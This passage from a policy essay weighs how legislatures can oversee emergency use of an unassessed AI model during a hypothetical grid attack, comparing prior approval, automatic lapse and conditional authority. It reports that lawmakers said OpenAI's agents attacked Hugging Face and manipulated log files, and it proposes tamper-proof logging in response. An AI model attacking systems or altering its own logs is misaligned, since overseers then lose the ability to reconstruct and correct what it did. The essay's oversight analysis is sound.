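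How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In variant B, the company might therefore have no duty to report the theft on that ground until the stolen copy had killed or injured someone. By then, legislators would have lost the weeks in which utilities could have prepared.

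Congress has even less to rely on, because there seems to be no general federal duty to report AI incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that in September 2026 ten House members from both parties warned their leaders against depending on "self-selected public reporting". The members pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to notice its own models' attack on Hugging Face. As in the Medicare breach, a duty to report would not have helped during that time.

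The members asked for legislation immediately, but the House was about to recess through the November elections. If the grid attack had happened that week, legislators could have received full notice on day 1 and still had no vote scheduled for day 30.

### Who can interpret the evidence

Congress once had its own experts for questions like these. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, under a board with equal numbers of members from each party and each chamber. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects such as missile defence, energy and medicine. In 1995 the new Republican majority stopped funding it, which saved about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its reports took too long and duplicated work by others. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

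The complaint about speed is fair for emergencies. OTA's major studies often took more than a year, so it could not have produced one on the grid model by day 30. But staff who had already studied AI in power systems could have told members in the first week which logs to ask for and which of the company's claims to doubt. Such an office is most useful in an emergency if it has done its research beforehand.

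Members of Congress can ask the Congressional Research Service for quick briefings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. Neither agency has a laboratory for testing frontier models. O'Keefe's proposed AI research office would help fill that gap.

Congress depends largely on the executive's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the tests themselves. Kessler named the center when House members asked him who had analysed the risk from Fable 5. The center used to share some of its work, and had taken a leading role in publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause its public reports on model reviews, Gizmodo reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. By November the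 center had a new name, and the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the White House had also approved the grid deployment, legislators would have to rely on experts who answered to the people under review.

Legislators can also receive more information than they can use. The number of reports the Defense Department must send to Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that AI could draft one of these reports in five hours instead of 200. Faster drafting may get reports to Congress sooner, but committee staff still have to read them and check their accuracy.

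### The GAO's review of ten military projects

The GAO gave Congress a rare look at military AI in a report published on October 14, 2026. It surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included tools that identify targets or process surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said the requirements for their projects didn't align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

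Most of the ten teams had at least begun to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding rules, so departing from them isn't illegal. The risks that six teams found are also hard to interpret, because a team that reports a risk may have tested its system more carefully than one that reports none.

The sample is too small to describe the whole department. Three "don't know" answers from ten randomly chosen projects would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The GAO did not choose its projects at random, so even that range may be wrong. The answers also came from people who worked on the projects and may not volunteer bad news.

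The GAO's findings on staffing are stronger because they don't depend on the sample. The division responsible for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. A legislature could not expect a division with three staff to provide much of an account of a single deployment at short notice.

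The review was also slow. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explains that it began with a provision in the Senate report on the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2025. That report dates from July 2024, so Congress waited more than two years for the answer. The Pentagon agreed to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by October 22.

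The GAO can't order an agency to follow its advice, so it asked Congress to consider directing the Pentagon to act on two older recommendations. One of them, on identifying which staff work on AI, dates from the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Legislators had known about that weakness for almost three years and could understand it, but they had not made the department act.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

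Even if legislators get a clear account of the grid deployment, they will already know how it ended, and this may distort their judgement. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions in medicine and gambling. In one case, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with heart disease. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Some descriptions ended with the patient recovering and others with his death, but the surgeon had the same information beforehand in both.

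The students rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient lived. Many did so even though they believed they should ignore the outcome. In 2023 Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the first experiment online with almost 700 people and again found a clear outcome bias.

After a disaster, people also overestimate how foreseeable it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, described a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. More than three-quarters of the participants who judged the decision beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that a flood had happened called the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructions meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference. Unlike these volunteers, legislators have staff and months to deliberate, but they also face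 party loyalty and angry voters.

The outcome of a deployment can be evidence of whether the minister was careful. Suppose legislators think the minister is equally likely to have been careful or reckless, and that a careful deployment ends in disaster 1% of the time and a reckless one 20% of the time. If there is a disaster, the chance that the minister was reckless rises from 50% to about 95%. If there isn't, the chance that the minister was careful rises only to about 55%, so a quiet outcome is very weak evidence of care.

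This is why a reckless deployment that does no harm is hard to condemn. Four out of five reckless deployments in the example do no harm, so there are no victims to testify, and the minister can call the critics alarmist. If the legislature grants indemnity whenever nothing goes wrong, it forgives 80% of reckless deployments and 99% of careful ones. With the $100 million penalty and 80% chance of detection used earlier, the expected penalty for a reckless deployment is $16 million, so a developer that stands to gain $30 million will go ahead.

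An averted disaster is hard to recognize for a similar reason. If the minister leaves the model off because of the hidden flaw, people see the blackout but not the deaths the flaw would have caused. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, to stop computers from misreading the year 2000. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were largely unnecessary.

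### What voters reward

Elected legislators also have to consider how voters judge disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with federal disaster spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent on relief, but not where it had spent on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

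This doesn't prove that voters are foolish, because relief arrives as a cheque or a repaired road, whereas many voters may never hear about a preparedness grant. The $15 estimate also depends on assumptions about how long the benefits last. In a study more favourable to voters, *Make It Rain?*, John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that voters punish politicians for bad weather but respond much more strongly to how politicians act after it. In both studies, voters seem to reward a visible response.

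Legislators who want to be re-elected have a reason to praise a minister who makes the dramatic decision to switch on a powerful model during a blackout. A minister who spent the previous two years paying for safety assessments and manual backup controls may get no credit, even if those measures saved more lives. An inquiry whose members don't face the same voters may therefore judge the emergency decision better.

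### Does later review judge better?

Defenders of review after the fact can reply that hindsight brings knowledge as well as bias. By day 30, engineers can study the logs, rerun the model, question the control-room staff and perhaps compare grids that used the model with grids that didn't. Legislators voting at hour six would have had only forecasts, mostly from the people who wanted permission. The attack is also over by day 30, so the government has fewer reasons for secrecy.

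The reply is convincing for decisions about the future. Whether to ban the model, replace exposed passwords or compensate patients depends on the current facts, and legislators know far more of them on day 30 than at hour six. But if the harm is irreversible, a rough judgement at hour six may still be more useful than a well-informed one on day 30.

The reply is weaker when legislators are deciding whether the minister deserves blame. That depends on what the minister knew or could have found out at hour six, and later discoveries can mislead legislators about what that was. Canada's inquiry had months to study its emergency and still reached a different conclusion from the courts. One remedy is to give engineers the evidence available at hour six and ask for their verdict before they learn how the model performed. The engineers will have heard about a national blackout, but they might not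 know whether the model had a hidden flaw.

### The records that must survive

Later review can judge the minister better than a prior vote only if it can reconstruct both what happened in the control rooms and what people knew. For the grid case, it would need:

1. **The model itself.** Engineers need the exact version, its settings and its instructions to repeat the tests that the company skipped.
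2. **Its inputs and actions.** A timed record should include every command the model sent to the grid and every human override.
3. **Measurements from other equipment.** Readings from circuit breakers and network monitors can help show whether the model stopped the attack or the attack was already fading.
4. **The evidence at hour six.** This includes failed tests, warnings from staff, safer tools that someone suggested, and messages between the minister and the company.
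5. **Access to the weights.** In variant B, these logs may show when the theft happened and whether the company knew.
6. **The times of disclosure.** Legislators need to know when each official learned of a problem and when that official told someone else.

AI makes the technical records harder to use. Joseph Chapa, a former US military officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that a small change in a statistical model's input can produce a very different output, and that reconstructing how a complex system reached a recommendation can be difficult. A model that failed during an attack might therefore behave well when engineers rerun it. Agents can also falsify the record. House members wrote that OpenAI's agents had manipulated log files during the attack on Hugging Face, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. The logs should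 go to a separate system that the model can't change.

Records of human decisions can also be lost. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared unconstitutional the Presidential Records Act, which has governed White House papers since 1978. White House staff no longer had to keep text messages unless they were the "sole record of official decision-making", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026). That rule is too narrow for an inquiry, because a formal memo on day one may record the decision to use the model, while a text at hour five shows that someone had warned the minister about a failed test.

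In *Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to WHCO on OLC Opinion on PRA* (2026), Schiff and other senators warned that losing such records would significantly harm congressional oversight. A White House spokeswoman told Good Morning America that "important records will be preserved", but this lets the people under review decide which records are important. The administration also argues that keeping everything is a burden and could discourage honest advice, as KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers* (2026) reports. The worry about honest advice has some merit, but a law could address it by delaying publication without allowing anyone to delete the records.

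A federal judge found a "substantial risk" that the White House was failing to preserve records, or soon would be. He ordered several White House offices to comply with the Presidential Records Act, but the order doesn't apply to the president or vice president, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*. At an October 16 hearing on the government's appeal, the judges pressed the government's lawyer hard, Foretek (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

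The Presidential Records Act wouldn't cover the company's files. Legislators would need a law that requires developers to keep evidence from the moment an emergency deployment starts, because the company may have deleted routine logs by day 10.

The Church Committee similarly lacked most of the original documents when it investigated MKULTRA, a CIA programme that included giving drugs to people without their knowledge. In 1973 the agency's director, Richard Helms, had ordered staff to destroy the files. In 1977, after the committee had finished, the agency found seven boxes of MKULTRA papers that had survived because staff had stored them with financial records.

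## Designs that combine fast action with legislative control

Legislators who review an emergency deployment a month later will have reliable logs and expert help only if a law provided for them beforehand. The same law can settle who may switch the model on, what the model may do and when the permission ends. It could require a minister to wait for a vote, let the minister act until the permission expires, or limit the minister's first steps to reversible ones.

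### Approval before deployment

O'Keefe published his proposal for prior approval in May 2026. He worries that AI will weaken one of the main checks on an American president, which is that other people have to carry out the orders. Soldiers and civil servants have consciences, reputations and a legal duty to uphold the Constitution, so some resist abuses. An agency could build AI systems that always obey, and a few such systems might eventually do nearly all of a department's work. The Senate already votes on who leads a department, and O'Keefe thinks the design of those systems would matter at least as much as the choice of leader.

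Under one design, Congress would ban AI by default in "protected use cases", which could include domestic intelligence and prosecutions, and pass an ordinary law for each exception. The ban would resemble the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps regular military forces out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows their use. Agencies would build and test prototypes with money from Congress, and ask the congressional committees which tests they want to see. When proposing a deployment, the president would name the people who may use the system and the changes they may make to it.

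The law that permits a deployment could set an date when the approval expires, or cancel the approval if the agency breaks a safeguard. It could also allow security updates while forbidding riskier uses of the same software.

Systems unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI, would need no separate vote. Neither would testing and development, because agencies can't propose a well-specified deployment without trying it first.

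O'Keefe prefers votes on particular systems because legislators can't write rules for every design choice in advance. They can more easily judge claims about one system, much as senators judge one nominee at a confirmation hearing. This approach seems right when there is time for a hearing.

His proposed Congressional AI Research Office would give each party its own staff, alongside some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority. The office would run some tests itself but rely heavily on tests by outsiders and the executive, so its staff would need to be able to recognize bad tests. Members of Congress could also try out prototypes there.

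Dividing the staff by party should help each party trust its own advice. But on day 10 of an emergency, when members need to know whether the model is safe to leave running, the division could be a disadvantage if the two staffs interpret the same logs differently. A shared staff would be better placed to handle emergencies.

#### When the attack can't wait for a vote

O'Keefe doesn't set out an emergency exception. The grid minister might not need one, because O'Keefe doesn't include defending the electricity supply in his list of candidate uses and would exempt many agencies' work entirely. If Congress added control of critical infrastructure to the list, the minister would have to leave the model off at hour six unless Congress had already approved it.

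Congress could approve a model for grid defence before an emergency. Agencies and utilities would test it in a simulated control room, and operators would practise with it. The minister would then have a lawful and familiar tool when an attack began. The main drawback is that the model would be old, since developers release new frontier models every few months, and the attackers might have a newer one. Congress could permit updates in advance, but replacing the whole model would hardly count as an update. The older model may still be safer than a stronger one that nobody has assessed, because operators understand it.

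A minister could exploit the exemption for testing by describing the deployment on day 0 as a trial. O'Keefe recognises this danger and wants a careful definition of testing. For the grid, the definition could exclude any test in which the model controls equipment that supplies real customers.

Critics could say that a gridlocked and polarised Congress is the wrong body to make complex technical decisions, and that it might cripple the government's ability to use AI. O'Keefe considers this perhaps the most compelling objection. He replies that he can't see AI transforming the executive well without stronger oversight. He also points out that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases.

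These precedents show that Congress can decide details, but not that it can do so in six hours. Delay is easier to accept for prosecutions, because prosecutors can keep working without the AI while they wait.

### Action first, with automatic lapse

The Cato Institute's October 2026 proposal would let a governor act first. Many state emergency laws, written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, a governor may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Cato fears that public alarm will lead officials to use these powers against AI before a real emergency occurs. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely.

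Besides the 14-day limit on a declaration that the legislature hasn't approved, the proposal has two main parts:

- **An objective trigger.** The governor would need verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety or a lab's own unchecked warning would not be enough.
- **Limits on duration and scope.** Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as suspending unrelated statutes.

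For the grid, the list of powers could matter more than the 14 days. A governor would have to suspend the assessment requirement to use the unassessed model lawfully. If the legislature had left that power off the list, the declaration would not permit using the model, even in the first hour.

Cato says that its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. This is true of the 14-day limit but less certain of the trigger. Six hours into a blackout, engineers may not know whether there was an attack, let alone whether the attackers used AI. A legislature could solve this by accepting a provisional finding at first and requiring a full one by day 3. The emergency would end at once if the full finding contradicted the governor. The technical body that makes the finding should also be independent of the governor, who may have asked for the model.

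#### Harm within hours

A 14-day time limit does little to prevent harm on the first day. Suppose a flawed model would injure 1,000 people if it ran for 30 days. The injuries might be spread evenly, or 900 might happen on the first day and the other 100 be spread over the next 29. The table shows how many injuries each time limit would prevent in each case if the legislature didn't renew the permission.

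| Permission lapses after | Injuries spread evenly | 900 injuries on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 533 | 55 |
| 3 days | 900 | 93 |
| 1 day | 967 | 100 |

When most of the harm comes early, even a one-day limit prevents only a tenth of it, so a legislature can't solve the problem by shortening the limit.

Cato would answer that the window is also meant to stop a temporary emergency from becoming permanent. That matters for the grid too, because utilities could come to depend on the model.

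The limit could also cause harm if utilities had to disconnect a model at midnight on day 14 while it was balancing the network. The law should require them to prepare for manual control from the start and allow a short supervised handover. It should also call the legislature into session automatically, as Schwab suggests.

### Authority with conditions written in advance

In the United States, the energy secretary can quickly order the owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures once the president identifies a grid security emergency in writing. Under eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), the Department of Energy tries to consult the industry first where practicable, and can require each company to give a detailed account of what it did. An order expires after 15 days at most. If a company has to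 break a rule under the Federal Power Act to obey an order, the department doesn't treat this as a violation unless the company was grossly negligent.

The energy secretary could perhaps use this power to make utilities connect the grid model. But the exemption covers rules under the Federal Power Act, so it would not excuse breaking a separate law on AI assessments. An AI developer also might not count as an owner, user or operator of the grid. The underlying statute, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, has a provision on notifying Congress, but the secretary needs only a new written finding from the president to renew an order for another 15 days.

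A legislature could write a similar power for emergency AI with stricter conditions, some of them borrowed from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending bill on emergency withdrawals. The statute in the table is invented, and nobody appears to have proposed the whole combination. The last column shows which parts are borrowed and which are new.

| Condition | What the law would require for the grid | Source |
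|---|---|---|
| Named actors | The energy minister and the grid regulator's chief engineer both sign; only listed utilities and developers take part | Grid emergency rules name the officials and the companies; the second signature is new |
| Reversible steps first | The model starts by monitoring and recommending | The Kill Switch Act has graduated steps for restricting a model; using such steps to introduce one is new |
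| Preserved evidence | The developer and utilities keep the weights, logs and messages from the moment they switch the model on | The Kill Switch Act requires developers to keep weights and system data after a shutdown order; the earlier start and the messages are new |
| Prompt notice | A committee with access to secrets hears within 48 hours | The Atlantic Council's proposal for orders restricting AI models |
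| Independent findings | Outside engineers report by day 3 | Cato's technical body and O'Keefe's research office; the deadline is new |
| Compensation | A fund pays injured patients first and recovers the money from a careless developer | The PREP Act has a fund; recovery from the developer is new |
| Expiry | The authority ends on day 14 unless the legislature renews it | Cato |

#### What counts as a reversible step

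At hour six, the model would read data from the network and recommend actions for human operators to carry out. After independent engineers confirmed that the operators could retake manual control, the model could operate a limited list of switches itself. Wider control would need a vote. Moving in stages preserves quasi-option value, because engineers learn how the model behaves while the minister can still stop it.

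The law would have to define "reversible" by the effect on people. An operator can close a circuit breaker again within seconds, but a patient may have died while the power was off. The first list of switches should therefore leave out those that supply hospitals, unless the hospitals have tested their backup power.

The law should also specify where the weights may be stored. In variant B, this choice could matter more than anything the legislature does on day 30. If the weights stay on the company's servers, the control rooms have to reach the model over a network that the attackers may cut. A local copy would keep working, but it would give thieves another place to steal the weights from. Legislators could require a separate communication line, or allow local copies only on specially protected hardware.

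Recommendations may not be enough if the attack moves faster than the operators can read them. The law could let the minister go further after recording the reasons, but without automatic protection from liability. The minister would be in roughly the position Gross describes, breaking the law openly and asking for forgiveness. Some ministers would be too cautious to do this, and hospitals could lose power as a result. A legislature that finds this unacceptable can allow bolder first steps, but it has to accept a greater risk of irreversible harm.

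#### The danger of a ready-made power

Officials might use a standing emergency power when there is no emergency. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act grants a power that applies during a war or an emergency. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used it to stop a Michigan utility from retiring the J.H. Campbell coal plant. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) explains that state and federal regulators had already found that the plant wasn't needed to keep the grid reliable.

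The department then kept issuing new orders. By spring 2026 the Campbell plant had run for nearly a year past its planned closure, according to POWER (2026), and a gas and oil plant at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, was on its third extension. The department had used Campbell's operating record to justify more emergency orders. A government could likewise defend keeping the grid model by arguing that it had worked well during the attack.

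The best reply is to stop the officials who used the power from renewing it themselves. Under the hypothetical law, renewal would require a finding by the independent engineers that the threat continued, and a vote of the legislature. A minister could still invent an emergency, but could lawfully take only limited steps without a vote during the first 14 days. This protection depends on legislators being willing to vote against their own party's government, and on the engineers keeping their jobs if they contradict the minister.

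### The grid example under each design

The comparison assumes that prior approval applies to the grid and that the legislature has not approved any model for it. It also assumes that, under automatic lapse, the minister can suspend the assessment requirement at hour six.

| Time | Prior approval | Automatic lapse | Conditional authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | The model stays off | The model takes control | The model recommends and operators decide |
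| Day 3 | The attack ends; no deployment to stop | The permission continues after the attack | Engineers report; utilities disconnect the model unless the threat continues |
| Day 10 | Legislators can study what a model might have done | Legislators hear of the deployment and have four days before it lapses | The committee has had notice since day 2 and the engineers' report for a week |
| Day 30 | Legislators can vote on a tool for the next attack | The permission lapsed on day 14 unless they renewed it | Legislators can decide on compensation and future powers |

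In variant A, prior approval prevents deaths caused by the model but not deaths caused by the blackout. Automatic lapse gives the minister the most freedom to stop the attack. The company can switch the model off on day 14, but people may already have died by then. Conditional authority should prevent some of the model's mistakes, because an operator can reject a dangerous recommendation, but a tired operator might accept everything the model suggests and provide little protection.

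In variant B, the lapse on day 14 does not affect the copied weights. Prior approval keeps the weights out of the control rooms, although somebody could still steal them from the company. Conditional authority has a similar advantage if the law requires the weights to stay on the company's servers. If somebody steals them anyway, the access records may reveal the theft by day 3. Utilities could then start replacing exposed passwords almost four weeks before the vote on day 30.

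The earlier calculation of lives saved shows what might be lost under the limits. Immediate deployment saved 100 lives but carried a 5% chance of a disaster that killed 300 people if the company could stop it and 3,000 if nobody could. Suppose a model limited to recommendations saves only 70 lives, but human operators and better-protected weights reduce the chance of disaster to 1%.

| Decision at hour six | If the company can stop a disaster | If nobody can stop it |
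|---|---|---|
| Give the model full control | +85 | −50 |
| Accept recommendations only | +67 | +40 |
| Leave the model off until a vote | 0 | 0 |

The minister won't know at hour six whether a disaster could be stopped. If *p* is the chance that it could not, full control saves 85 − 135*p* lives on average, and recommendations save 67 − 27*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one in six, and above that the minister should accept only recommendations. This threshold depends on invented numbers, but the comparison shows that before writing the law, a legislature would need to ask its experts how much the model can help without direct control and how likely it is that somebody could steal it.

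| | Prior approval | Automatic lapse | Conditional authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, unless the legislature has already approved a tool | Fast, if the governor can act on a provisional finding | Fast for limited steps |
| Reversibility | Strong, because deployment waits for the vote | Ends the permission but not its effects | Limits irreversible effects at the start |
| Information | Test results before the decision | Depends on what the government discloses before the deadline | Early notice, preserved logs and outside findings |
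| Accountability | Legislators share responsibility for the deployment | The executive must win a vote to continue | Named officials lose protection if they exceed their authority |
| Risk of abuse | Officials may call a deployment a test | Officials may declare a needless emergency, and a friendly majority may renew it | A ready-made power tempts officials, though it starts with limited steps |

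Prior approval is the best choice for AI that a government plans to use in prosecutions or domestic intelligence. Conditional authority is better for responding to an attack on the grid, and it should lapse automatically. It is also the hardest design to write, because legislators have to agree on technical limits for an emergency they haven't seen.

### Bills that contain parts of these designs

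No bill in the US Congress or the British Parliament appears to contain the whole conditional design. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest in its technical requirements, although it is meant for emergency withdrawal. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and be able to stop a model and cut off its users. That ability would make variant A more likely than an outcome nobody can control. The rules could require gradual measures, such as slowing a model, disabling a capability or moving its work to a backup system.

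Under the bill, Congress would have little control over a shutdown order. The homeland security secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. The order would not lapse or need a vote. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The bill provides no compensation for customers who lose service because of a mistaken order.

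A developer that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That penalty may deter a developer, but not a thief who secretly runs a copied model.

By late November 2026 the bill was still in committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before new members arrived in January. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not cover an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test.

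As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A state might then be unable to require developers to give prompt notice of an emergency deployment. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

Senator Sanders's bill and its House counterpart set a stricter default. Developers could not train or modify advanced systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This resembles O'Keefe's default ban, but the pause would end when the department was ready, without a vote on each deployment. During an attack on the grid, a utility might be able to use a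 model already on the market, but the developer could not modify it to fix a flaw. The current administration opposes this approach. FAS, a science policy organisation, reports that the administration's June 2026 executive order rules out mandatory licensing for AI development.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down AI systems or data centres. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) would require a report to Parliament within seven days, and the minister would have to try to arrange a debate in each House, though the debate would not decide whether the shutdown continued. The High Court could order compensation after some enforcement actions. Data centres would hold regular emergency exercises, which would be useful for deployment too, because a law that requires manual control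 on day 14 works only if operators have practised it. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early June.

Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the government rejected it, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. This objection is strong against variant B but much weaker against variant A, where a minister only needs to disconnect a model from British control rooms.

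On October 19 the UK government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These inspections and tests could give ministers independent findings, but Parliament would still need its own right to see them.

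The government also plans to look at how organisations could report near misses, as HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) notes. Such reports could reveal reckless emergency deployments that happened to harm nobody and that legislators would otherwise probably never hear about.
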